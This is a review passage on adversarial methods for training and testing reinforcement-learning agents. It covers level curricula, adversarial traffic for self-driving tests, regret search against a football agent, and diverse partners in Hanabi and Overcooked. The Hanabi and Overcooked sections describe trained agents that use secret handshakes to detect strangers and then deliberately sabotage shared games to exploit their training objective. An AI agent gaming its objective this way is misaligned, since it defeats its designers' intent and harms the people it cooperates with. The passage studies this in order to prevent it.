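The score, $p(1-p)$, is zero for levels the victim never or always solves, and peaks at 0.25 when the victim succeeds half the time. Roughly, $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the victim a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is how much room it has to improve. The method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), runs the victim on thousands of random levels, keeps those with the highest scores for practice, and repeats the search as the victim changes.

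To compare methods, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each trained victim did worst, and ran that victim on them again. SFL did best on these worst levels in the robot task and in mazes. Its advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On the robot task, the methods had similar success rates averaged over all levels, and in mazes most methods were about equal on the usual hand-built tests.

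A comparison by Rutherford and colleagues shows how much depends on knowing which levels are solvable. When success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, the regret on a solvable level is $1-p$, where $p$ is the victim's success rate. Using this score to choose levels matched SFL when they chose only from levels known to be solvable, but when they chose from all levels, the victim did badly because it trained on impossible ones. Without the check for solvability, $1-p$ rewards the victim's failure, which is the minimax objective.

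Learnability requires no separate check that a level is solvable, because a level scores above zero only if the victim has solved it at least once. However, a difficult level scores the same as an impossible one until the victim first solves it. The method also needs many extra attempts to estimate $p$, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails. Training could still stagnate, because a victim that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the T-maze the highest possible learnability.

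Results from 2025 and 2026 don't show that either approach is better in general. In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) improved the regret estimate by adding a measure of how badly a model predicts what will happen next in the level. They also prioritized levels that seemed to help the victim with other levels. After 10,000 updates, their victims solved at least as many unfamiliar mazes as victims of PLR and ACCEL did after 20,000, but the maze comparison did not include SFL.

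Mead and colleagues returned to a trained designer, but had it build the maze as the victim explores, so that the designer can receive rewards along the way. They also introduced a new estimate of regret that favours levels in which the victim does worse than it predicted. They report that the combination at least matched replay methods in small environments and did much better in large ones, where random generation seldom produces a useful level. The estimate can be too high for an impossible level, so they set it to zero for any level the victim has never solved. Like learnability, it therefore also gives a score of zero to solvable levels that the victim has not yet solved.

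*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses $p(1-p)$, based on findings by Rutherford and colleagues. Developers of task-writing language models also use rewards based on success rates. The case for learnability is strongest when attempts take little compute and random generation produces some useful levels.

### Making the proposer go first

Another way to rule out impossible tasks is to make the adversary complete each task before setting it. Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced this method, which they called asymmetric self-play. *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021) used it to train a simulated robot arm. One agent, Alice, moves objects around a table for a fixed number of steps. The final arrangement becomes the goal for a second agent, Bob. The goal is known to be reachable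 because Bob controls an identical arm and starts from the same arrangement as Alice.

Alice earns 5 if Bob fails and nothing if he succeeds. When Bob fails, he also learns by imitating what Alice did. Plappert and colleagues don't have him imitate her on goals he has already reached, because she may have reached them clumsily or by accident. Bob later stacked blocks, set a table and solved simple puzzles, although nobody had trained him directly on those tasks.

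A reachable goal may still be useless. Alice could knock an object off the table, so Plappert and colleagues end the episode if she does. They also give her an extra point for a valid goal and subtract 3 points if she leaves an object outside the permitted area. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (2024) describes such penalties as a way for developers to specify which kinds of goal they want. The proof of solvability also depends on Alice and Bob facing the same situation. Dennis and colleagues point out that Alice sets tasks within an existing environment, whereas a PAIRED designer can build new environments.

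### Using regret to find a football team's weaknesses

Regret can also help test a victim that has finished training. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was then the strongest program for a simulated 11-a-side football game. The paper's method, MADRID, uses regret to search for starting positions of the players and the ball from which TiZero plays badly.

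MADRID replaces the single antagonist with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple built-in bots. For each starting position, a reference policy plays against TiZero, and TiZero plays against itself. A goal for the team under test counts as 1, a goal against it as −1, and no goal as 0. The estimated regret is the reference policy's result minus TiZero's result in the same role. If no policy can defend the position, both results are −1 and the regret is zero. A positive regret means that an existing policy did better from the same position, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true regret, apart from the effects of chance.

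MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas. For each area and each reference policy, it keeps the position with the highest regret so far, and it makes small random changes to stored positions to look for ones with higher regret. Keeping a separate record for each area stops the search from returning the same weakness repeatedly. In about 90% of the positions it found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference policy scored against TiZero within 128 steps of a 3,000-step game.

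In the recordings, TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, shot into its own goal when not under pressure, and took shots from narrow angles when a reference policy would have moved to a better position first. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents rather than tackle them, so an attacker could sometimes walk past three of them and score.

The size of each weakness is less certain, because the game involves chance and Samvelyan and colleagues averaged only four runs for each estimate. A search that keeps the highest of many noisy estimates will probably keep some that are too high. The positions it finds are also unusual, since TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies on average from random starting positions.

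## Simulated traffic that causes unavoidable crashes

Developers test self-driving software in simulators because serious crashes are too rare on real roads to provide enough examples. To find crashes faster, they can train the simulated traffic to cause them. The victim is the software driving the tested car, and the adversary controls other drivers or pedestrians. If the adversary is rewarded only for collisions, it can make a driver hit the car, or make a pedestrian step out when the car is too close to stop.

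A crash harms both cars, so an adversarial driver that rams another car just to make it crash is sabotaging itself. In *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi (2019) trained such a driver by rewarding it only when the tested car failed. The tested car and the adversary each failed in 98.0% of episodes.

Removing the self-sabotage does not guarantee a useful test. A driver who selfishly pulls out to save a few seconds may still leave the tested car no room to stop. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that only require the other traffic to behave plausibly. Conversely, a driver who sets out to ram the car from far away may give it plenty of time to escape.

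### How adaptive stress testing rewards a crash

In many settings an adversary can almost always force a failure, so Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out to find the most likely failure. Their example is an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which is possible but unlikely. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and other researchers soon applied the method to cars.

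The adversary controls whatever is random in the simulation, such as the wind, sensor errors or the movements of pedestrians. Each choice it makes is a disturbance $x$, and a probability model gives the likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ of that disturbance in state $s$. The adversary's reward is

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

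$R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The distance $d$ measures how far the episode was from a failure, which helps an adversary that has not yet caused a crash distinguish near misses from attempts that were not close. The last term penalises unlikely behaviour. Logarithms turn products into sums, so adding this term over an episode gives the log-likelihood of the whole sequence of disturbances. Among the sequences that end in a crash, the adversary gets the highest reward for the most likely one.

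Lee and colleagues advise making the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ large enough that the adversary prioritises finding a failure over finding a likely one. The likelihood term therefore ranks crashes but doesn't rule any out. This could become a bigger problem as the tested car improves. If the car copes with all ordinary behaviour, the most likely remaining crash may be one in which a pedestrian runs into it, and the search will return that crash.

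Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried the method on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary received 0 points for a collision and lost 10,000 if an episode ended without one, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. It also received a small penalty at each step, which grew as the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensor errors moved away from their averages.

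Koren and colleagues ran the search from three starting arrangements. In one, the car hit a pedestrian who kept walking, because it ignored people until they had stepped into the road. They blamed the car and suggested that it should watch the kerb as well. In the other two they blamed a pedestrian, and concluded that the crashes did not show a designer what to improve. The total penalty for unlikely behaviour was 1.7 for the informative crash and 62 and 52 for the others. The penalty therefore favoured the informative crash, but it could not produce one in the arrangements where the search had found none.

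The ranking is also only as good as the probability model. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve centred on zero, whether or not a car is coming. Under that model, walking steadily into a car's path is more probable than stopping to let the car pass. They left a more realistic pedestrian model for later work.

### Counting only crashes that are the car's fault

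Koren and colleagues suggested counting only crashes for which the tested car is responsible as failures. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) did this in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that would prevent all collisions if everyone followed them.

RSS first works out a minimum safe distance. For a car travelling at speed $v$ towards something that is not moving along the road, such as a crossing pedestrian, the distance is

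$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b},$$

where $\rho$ is the reaction time, $a$ is the most the car might accelerate before it reacts, and $b$ is the braking that the rules demand. A similar formula covers sideways distance. When two road users are too close in both directions, RSS prescribes a proper response, which usually means braking at least as hard as $b$. Corso and colleagues count a step as improper if the car fails to respond in this way.

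In their version of the reward, a crash counts as a failure only if the share of improper steps exceeds a chosen threshold. They also replaced the distance term with one based on that share, on the assumption that a car that is driving badly is closer to a crash. (The published formula subtracts the share, which would steer the adversary away from bad driving by the car. This is probably a misprint.)

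They trained an adversary with each reward and sampled 1,000 episodes from each. With the original reward, the car did nothing improper in most crashes. In a typical one, the car slowed down and a pedestrian walked into its side as it passed. With the fault-based reward, the car drove improperly in every crash, and in most of them it did so for more than a quarter of the steps. This was expected, because the reward counted only crashes with improper driving. The more useful finding is that the car had faults that the original search mostly missed.

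In the paper's example of a crash that was the car's fault, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it because of sensor noise, which the adversary also controlled. Under RSS, the car is at fault, but whether the crash reveals a realistic weakness depends on how likely such noise is, so the fault term can't replace the likelihood term.

The verdict also depends on the values used in the formula. Corso and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay. With their other settings, the safe distance for a car travelling at 25 miles per hour is about 9 metres. A reaction time of one second would increase it to about 22 metres. They warn that industrial users should choose these values carefully, because the values affect which failures the search finds.

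Some of the blameless crashes occurred because the search kept finding the same kind of failure. In a separate experiment with two cars and two pedestrians, the original reward produced 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to the lead car after it had stopped well short of the crosswalk. Corso and colleagues ran the search again with a bonus for failures unlike those already found, and no rule about fault. This time a pedestrian approached the car in 15 of the 25 failures, the lead car braked too little in 4, and the second car followed too closely in 6.

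### Giving the other drivers something to lose

The pedestrian in adaptive stress testing has no interests of its own. Wachi's method, FailMaker-AdvRL, gives each adversary a "personal reward" for driving well, and adds a reward for harm:

$$r = r_{\text{personal}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{harm}}.$$

In the driving experiment, an adversary earned its personal reward by staying close to a human-driven path and keeping up its speed. Ramming the tested car would reduce that reward. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of harm relative to the personal reward.

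When the harm reward arrived only at the end of an episode, the adversary did little more damage than one trained just to drive well. Wachi therefore added three techniques. The first spreads the harm reward over the episode, giving more to the steps when the adversary was near the tested car. The second reruns a failed episode with one adversary at a time, then with pairs, to identify which could cause the failure, and rewards only those. The third keeps failed episodes, which are rare at first, at a fixed share of the training examples.

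| How the single adversary was trained | Tested car failed | Adversary failed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal reward only | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Harm reward only | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Both rewards | 5.4% | 1.9% |
| Both, with harm reward spread over steps | 42.3% | 1.8% |
| As above, with reruns to assign credit | 65.6% | 2.0% |
| All three techniques | 78.1% | 2.8% |

The final adversary made the tested car fail in 78.1% of episodes, while itself failing about as rarely as an ordinary driver. In one episode it got the tested car to hit a rock without touching anything itself. This is good evidence against self-sabotage, but weaker evidence of faults in the tested car. Wachi also counted very late arrivals as failures, so the failures may not all be crashes. The reruns assign credit among the adversaries without checking whether the tested car could have done better. Oddly, the reruns helped a lot here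 even though there was only one adversary to credit.

*KG-ASG* (2026) selects the type of collision to aim for and assigns main and supporting roles to vehicles before generating their movements.

### Searching for a way out

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, checked what the tested car could have done to avoid the crash. Their method, STRIVE, starts from eight-second clips of real traffic and adjusts the other vehicles' movements until one hits the tested car. A model trained on real traffic turns a short list of numbers into a path for each vehicle. STRIVE searches over those numbers and penalises combinations to which the model assigns a low probability.

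After STRIVE produces a crash, it holds the other vehicles to their paths and searches for a path that lets the tested car avoid the collision. If it can't find one, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario. They found such a path for 82.4% of crashes when the tested car replayed a human driver's recorded path, and for 86.8% when a rule-based program drove it. Crashes in which another vehicle hit the tested car from behind were the most likely to have no solution.

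STRIVE was also compared with a simpler adversary that had no traffic model. On scenes where both methods caused a crash, the search found a way to avoid 83.5% of STRIVE's crashes and 73.4% of the simpler adversary's. Plausible traffic therefore led to a smaller share of unavoidable crashes, but about one in six still had no solution.

The crashes that passed the filter helped improve the rule-based program. New settings reduced its collision rate from 68.6% to 51.4% on crash scenarios held back for testing, but raised it from 4.6% to 6.0% in ordinary traffic. Giving the program separate settings for dangerous situations brought the rate in ordinary traffic back to 4.6%, with a rate of 54.3% on the crash scenarios. Many of the remaining head-on and rear-end crashes happened because the program could not change lanes.

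A path found by this search is only weak evidence that a driver could have avoided the crash, because the search knows in advance where every other vehicle will go, which no driver does. The search can also miss a path that exists. A more direct proof is another driver that avoids the crash. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing uses this approach. It runs two systems in parallel and rewards failures of the tested system that the baseline avoids, which is similar to using regret, but it doesn't detect mistakes that both systems make.

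Mei and colleagues write solvability into the adversary's objective. Their generator lowers the tested car's return as far as it can, provided that

$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \phi') \geq \delta_{\text{safe}},$$

where $J(\pi,\phi')$ is the return of driving policy $\pi$ in scenario $\phi'$, and $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is a minimum standard of safety. At least one possible driver must be able to get through. Nobody can check every possible driver, so they use a rule-based expert to build a set of preferred and rejected scenarios, and then train the generator on those comparisons.

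A victim that is still learning can't learn anything from an unavoidable crash, just as it can't from column E. Mei and colleagues argue that training on such crashes makes a car overcautious or stops it learning altogether. They report that their system needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with, and that the resulting car had fewer collisions and completed more of its routes. The system also predicts which scenarios the car is ready for, so these improvements can't be attributed to solvability alone.

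### How many crashes are avoidable

Recent studies report the share of crashes that were avoidable, but their definitions of "avoidable" differ widely. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the careful and competent human driver described in United Nations Regulation R157. They blame the tested car for a crash if a computer model of that driver would have avoided it. They trained their adversary to cause such crashes and used two other driver models as a check.

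*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write crash scenarios, has a simpler test for whether a crash was avoidable. It counts a crash as avoidable if, at any sampled moment shortly before it, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or enough space ahead to stop. The stopping distance is $v^2/(2 \times 6.5) + 1.5$, or about 16 metres at 50 kilometres per hour.

| Work | Tested driver or traffic | Test of avoidability | Avoidable share |
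|---|---|---|---|
| Rempe and colleagues | Rule-based program | Search finds a safe path | 86.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | City traffic | Main driver model avoids the crash | 88.7% |
| Xiao and colleagues | City traffic | All three driver models avoid it | 73.8% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Motorway traffic | Main driver model avoids it | 76.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Roundabouts | Main driver model avoids it | 57.5% |
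| *Teach-to-Crash* | Simulator's built-in driver, set-up A | Enough space beside or ahead | 39.8% |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | Learned driver, set-up A | Enough space beside or ahead | 84.1% |
| *Teach-to-Crash* | Simulator's built-in driver, set-up B | Enough space beside or ahead | 80.3% |

The percentages are not comparable across papers because the standards differ. Rempe and colleagues found a way to avoid more than 80% of STRIVE's crashes, but when Xiao and colleagues applied their own standard to them, they found that the tested car was rarely to blame. STRIVE's search may use a swerve planned with full knowledge of what will happen, whereas the careful-driver models mostly brake, after a delay. Reliance on braking may also explain the low figure for roundabouts, where vehicles often approach from the side.

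The *Teach-to-Crash* test is lenient, because a car may have had 5 metres of space beside it at a moment when it had no reason to use it. The share of crashes counted as avoidable also depends heavily on the driver, and it more than doubled in the same set-up when a learned driver replaced the built-in one. The share therefore reflects the tested car's weaknesses as well as how much chance the adversary leaves it to avoid a crash.

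An avoidable crash can still be unrealistic if it involves physically impossible motion. Xiao and colleagues report low rates of such motion, 0.04% in city traffic and 2.32% on roundabouts. But when they gave the adversary a simpler model of how a driver might move, only 25.0% of the crashes that the careful driver would have avoided were free of impossible motion, compared with 97.2% for the full version.

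*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a test with a real car on a closed road. The researchers re-enacted two situations like the ones their adversary had generated, 15 times each. The car reacted too late to a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstruction in 73.3% of runs, and failed to avoid an accelerating scooter during a left turn in 60%. The researchers call this definitive evidence that the scenarios reveal physical risks. The test shows that the failures also happen outside the simulator, but the researchers don't report how a careful human driver would have done, a comparison that is especially needed for the pedestrian case.

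### What the remedies hide

A likelihood penalty steers the search away from reckless drivers, who are rare but real. Adaptive stress testing worsens this problem by treating disturbances as independent from one step to the next. A drunk driver stays drunk for the whole journey, but unless the simulation keeps track of that, the adversary is penalised for each strange movement as if it were a new coincidence. Rempe and colleagues used traffic recordings that contained no collisions, so a strong likelihood penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the tested car. They reduced the penalty almost to zero for whichever vehicle was closest to a collision, so that it applied mainly to the other vehicles. The closest vehicle still had to move like a real car.

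Wachi's personal reward leaves out drivers who don't protect themselves. His final adversaries failed in about 3% of episodes, so they can't have caused many crashes that harmed both sides. Many real collisions do harm both sides, and a tested car needs to cope with a driver who is drunk or asleep.

A car can be blameless under the rules even when it could have done better. In an example from Corso and colleagues, the car brakes hard for an approaching pedestrian and still hits them. Its behaviour is proper under RSS at every step, so their fault-based search would not count the crash. Yet RSS requires no response until the distance has become unsafe, and a cautious driver might have slowed down on first seeing the pedestrian. If fault depends on the share of improper steps, one brief but fatal lapse in a long episode could also fall below the threshold.

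Solvability filters can also discard crashes that the car itself caused. STRIVE can change only the last six seconds of an eight-second clip. If the car was already going too fast when those six seconds began, the search may find no way to avoid the crash and discard it, even though the car's earlier driving had made it unavoidable. Discarding the crash also loses any information about its severity. Even when a collision is unavoidable, a car that brakes sooner may hit a pedestrian at a much lower speed.

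## Hanabi and Overcooked partners that sabotage strangers

In cooperative games, researchers also use adversarial training to produce practice partners. An agent that will work with strangers needs experience of many ways of playing, and self-play usually gives it only one. In Overcooked, for example, a cook trained by self-play might expect its partner to bring onions from the right, and may not react sensibly when a person brings them from the left. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) define a convention as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. They want to train a set of agents with different conventions, and then one final agent that can work with all of them.

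Defining "different" is difficult. Some earlier methods reward agents for choosing different actions in the same situation, but two cooks can take different routes to the same pot and still work together perfectly. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a humanoid robot that varies the timing of its finger wiggles instead of learning new ways to walk.

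### Using low scores to measure difference

Cross-play minimisation measures difference by how badly two agents do together. Let $J(\pi,\pi')$ be the expected shared return when $\pi$ plays with $\pi'$, and let $D$ be the set of agents trained so far. A new agent is trained to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \Big[\, J(\pi,\pi) - \alpha \max_{\pi'\in D} J(\pi,\pi') \,\Big].$$

The first term is the new agent's self-play score. The second is its cross-play score with the existing agent it scores highest with, and $\alpha$ sets how much that score counts against it. The new agent is therefore an adversary to the existing agents and a teammate to its own copy. An agent that always blocked the plate dispenser would do badly on this objective, because it would also score zero in self-play.

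Sarkar and colleagues derive this objective from what a good set of partners should achieve. Suppose each stranger could be matched with the most compatible agent in the set. Adding $\pi$ to the set then raises the average score by at least

$$p(\pi)\Big[\,J(\pi,\pi)-\max_{\pi'\in D}J(\pi,\pi')\,\Big],$$

where $p(\pi)$ is the probability of meeting a stranger who plays like $\pi$. Nobody knows this probability, so the training objective leaves it out. That omission matters, because an agent that ruins games with strangers can make the bracket very large, even though hardly any real partner would behave that way.

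The objective works well when agents cannot recognise each other. Sarkar and colleagues tested it in a game in which two players each choose left or right several times without seeing the other's choices. Many sequences of choices lead to one kind of success, but only one leads to the other. A method that rewarded different actions almost always trained both agents to reach the first kind. With cross-play minimisation, the second agent consistently learned the rarer solution.

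Charakorn et al. (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, introduced LIPO, a method of this kind that trains the whole set of agents at once. They report that it consistently found more solutions than other methods in several games with multiple goals. In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, generalist agents trained with LIPO's partners were also more robust. But LIPO has no safeguard against an agent that recognises a stranger and gives up. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) argues more broadly that measures of this kind are heuristic and that optimising them can miss some teammate policies.

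### How agents recognise a stranger

Suppose a good pair can earn 10 points and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The table compares three possible new agents, with scores chosen for illustration.

| New agent | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the existing convention | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Uses a different convention | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| Uses the existing convention, but ruins the game if its partner fails to answer a signal | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 |

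The last agent gets the highest score even though it has learned nothing new about the task. The signal lowers its self-play score by only 0.1, because its copy always answers. Its readiness to ruin the game doesn't lower that score at all, because two copies never reach the situation in which they would do it.

Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a handshake. In their Overcooked illustration, one cook puts a plate in a strange place. A copy of that cook would pick it up, but a stranger would keep fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook sabotages the game, for instance by doing nothing for the rest of the episode, even though the two cooks might otherwise have worked well together.

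Cui and colleagues found the same behaviour in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see their partner's cards but not their own. The players try to stack cards of five colours, each in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint about the partner's cards, discards a card or tries to play one. Hints are limited, so good pairs develop conventions about what a hint means beyond its literal content. The pair loses one of three lives when either player plays a card that doesn't fit on its stack. In the version Cui and colleagues used, losing all three ends the game with a score of zero, so a saboteur can force a zero by playing three such cards.

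A simplified version of LIPO was trained against four existing Hanabi agents. Rank Bot prefers hints about rank, Color Bot prefers hints about colour, and Clone Bot imitates human games. OBL was trained by off-belief learning, which discourages secret codes. In a quarter of its practice games, the new agent played with one of these agents and received the negative of the score. It learned to score almost 24 out of 25 with a copy of itself and practically zero with the existing agent.

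Cui and colleagues tested whether the low scores came from sabotage by counting how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The plain adversaries did this between 1.1 and 2.4 times per game. They also caused 2.67 of the three lost lives on average, whereas both players should make mistakes if the problem were only a clash of conventions.

The lowest count, for the adversary to Color Bot, probably understates the problem, because a colour hint often doesn't prove that a card is unplayable, and this adversary played cards it had received no hint about. The plain adversaries also sabotaged games with the three agents they hadn't trained against, about 1.6 times per game. They had apparently learned to detect any partner other than their own copy.

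### Reinterpreting the hidden cards

Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, makes the same visible history compatible with either partner. Many different hands could fit the hints and moves a Hanabi player has seen, and which hands are likely depends on the partner's conventions. For example, a card hinted as red is probably playable if the partner uses colour hints to mean "play this card", but it may not be with another partner.

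At each turn, the training program runs a short imaginary continuation of the game:

1. With probability $\lambda$, it chooses the existing agent as the partner. Otherwise it chooses a copy of the new agent.
2. It draws a set of hidden cards that fits the visible history. If the partner is the existing agent, the draw assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. If the partner is a copy, the draw uses the conventions of an earlier version of the new agent.
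3. It applies the new agent's action to those cards and lets the chosen partner reply.
4. It rewards the new agent for the points scored, or penalises it for them if the partner was the existing agent.

The real game then continues with the new agent's action. Either partner could appear after any visible history, so the new agent can no longer infer from a strange opening move whether points will count for or against it. It can still gain by giving hints that its copy would understand and the existing agent would misread.

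The second step also discourages arbitrary codes. The first version of the new agent interprets past moves as if a random player had made them, so it can rely only on what a hint literally reveals. Each of the six later versions builds on the conventions of the one before. The program lowers $\lambda$ from 0.25 to zero over the course of these versions, so the last ones train with no reward for failing with the existing agent.

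| Existing agent | Method | Self-play | With the existing agent | Between separate training runs | Sabotages per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | Plain | 23.86 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 2.36 |
| Rank Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.22 | 1.94 | 24.09 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | Plain | 23.90 | 0.01 | 1.36 | 1.14 |
| Color Bot | ADVERSITY | 24.03 | 2.98 | 10.93 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | Plain | 23.90 | 0.00 | 6.22 | 2.17 |
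| Clone Bot | ADVERSITY | 23.94 | 7.48 | 21.38 | 0.05 |
| OBL | Plain | 23.82 | 0.00 | 3.39 | 2.04 |
| OBL | ADVERSITY | 24.11 | 9.07 | 8.33 | 0.09 |

ADVERSITY reduced sabotage to at most 0.1 cards per game, close to the 0.057 cards that OBL plays by mistake or as a gamble when paired with a copy of itself. ADVERSITY's agents caused 1.42 of the three lost lives, about half, as expected if both partners were trying.

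ADVERSITY consistently taught the adversary to Rank Bot to use colour hints to point out playable cards. In one set of tests, this adversary scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with both Color Bot and OBL, which suggests that its conventions were sensible but not shared by Rank Bot. The plain adversary to Rank Bot scored no more than about 1 with any of the four partners.

The results were worse when OBL was the existing agent. In the same tests, the resulting ADVERSITY agent scored less than 5 with all seven other agents. It rarely played a card that it knew was unplayable, so this doesn't look like sabotage, but an agent that works only with its copy isn't a very useful practice partner. Separate training runs against OBL and Color Bot also produced agents that often failed to work together.

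Cui and colleagues say the main limitation is the amount of computation the method needs. It also requires a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions and have hidden information to reinterpret. Overcooked doesn't meet these requirements, because both cooks can see the whole kitchen. If two copies of an agent would always move the misplaced plate, an agent whose partner leaves it there can be sure the partner is a stranger, because no hidden information could explain the partner's choice.

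### Switching to self-play without warning

CoMeDi, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, removes the certainty in another way. It adds "mixed-play" episodes, which have two phases. In the first, the program randomly chooses whether the new agent or the existing one acts for each player at each step. The second phase begins at a random moment, and the new agent then controls both players until the end. Only the second phase counts towards training, and the new agent earns the normal positive reward for it.

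The full objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \Big[\, J(\pi,\pi)-\alpha J(\pi,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi,\pi^*) \,\Big],$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing agent, $J_M$ is the expected return from the second phase of mixed-play, and $\beta$ is its weight. CoMeDi trains the agents one at a time and keeps the earlier ones fixed.

The abandoned plate is now an unreliable warning. Suppose it appears with frequency $c$ in cross-play and $m$ in the scored part of mixed-play, and that the two cooks could still earn $R$ from there. Giving up raises the objective by roughly $\alpha cR$ through cross-play and lowers it by $\beta mR$ through mixed-play, so sabotage helps only if $\alpha c > \beta m$, which a large enough $\beta$ prevents.

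This reasoning assumes that the agent can't find out which kind of episode it is in without losing reward. After a switch to self-play, it could put down another plate and wait for its partner to respond. Repeating this signal lowers the mixed-play score if it takes time away from the task, but if it doesn't, the agent can repeat it at every step and mixed-play stops working. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest removing such signals from the environment or making them reduce the reward.

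They measured the effect of $\beta$ in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line of five spaces, and at each of two steps both must move one or two spaces left or right. They gain a point each time they land on the same space, so a perfect score is 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so it is an obvious form of sabotage.

| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
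|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second agent had the lowest cross-play score, which its objective rewarded, but it achieved this partly by stepping off the line. It also gave up some of its self-play score, apparently to make its signals. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 gave perfect self-play and no obvious sabotage. At a weight of 1, the second agent copied the first agent's movements in 24% of games, so too much weight on mixed-play reduces the variety the method is supposed to create.

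Sarkar and colleagues also wrote two simple partners by hand, one that breaks ties by moving left and one that breaks them by moving right. The first trained agent scored 1.368 with the right-moving partner but only 0.384 with the left-moving one. The second agent, trained with $\beta=0.5$, scored 1.384 with the left-moving partner, so together the two agents covered both conventions.

### Testing CoMeDi with people

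For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues trained sets of eight agents with and without mixed-play. They used each set to train one final agent, which practised with itself while imitating how the eight agents behaved in self-play. Twenty-five people recruited online played 40-second rounds with the final agents, with an agent trained only by self-play, and with one based on ADAP, which rewards agents for acting differently from each other. Scores are the average number of dishes served.

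| Final agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Cross-play minimisation without mixed-play | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play only | 2.08 | 3.68 |

CoMeDi did significantly better than every other agent in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, where the cooks easily get in each other's way, it also beat the average of 3.25 for people who played with a human expert. That comparison is weaker because a separate group of eight people played with the expert, in person, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

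The study is good evidence that CoMeDi produces a better partner for people, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from preventing sabotage. The final agents were trained to imitate only self-play, so their training data didn't include the eight agents' behavior with strangers. Handshakes could still have harmed the final agents by adding pointless movements to that data, or by filling the set of eight with agents that used the same strategy. The CoMeDi agents were also better at the game. In Coordination Ring, the weakest of the eight served an average of 4.92 dishes in self-play, compared with 4.56 for the strongest agent trained without mixed-play.

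Sarkar and colleagues also checked which conventions the 25 participants used in Coordination Ring. Twenty of them most often used the one that ordinary self-play had found. The self-play agent still had the lowest score, presumably because nobody followed that convention all the time. CoMeDi's final agent has no memory, however, and one participant complained that it sometimes broke the flow after a while.

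Sarkar and colleagues also paired the final agents with two unfamiliar trained partners in each of five simulated kitchens. CoMeDi did better than cross-play minimisation without mixed-play in eight of the ten comparisons. With one partner in one kitchen, the plain self-play agent did much better than both, with 4.52 dishes against 2.94 for CoMeDi. Sarkar and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the agent and its partner happening to have matching conventions.

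### Counting agents that leave the arena

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* compares the methods more directly in a bounded area of moving particles, where two agents have to meet at any one of four checkpoints. The researchers trained eight agents with each method, paired each agent with those before it in the set, and counted an episode as sabotage if an agent ended it early by leaving the bounded area.

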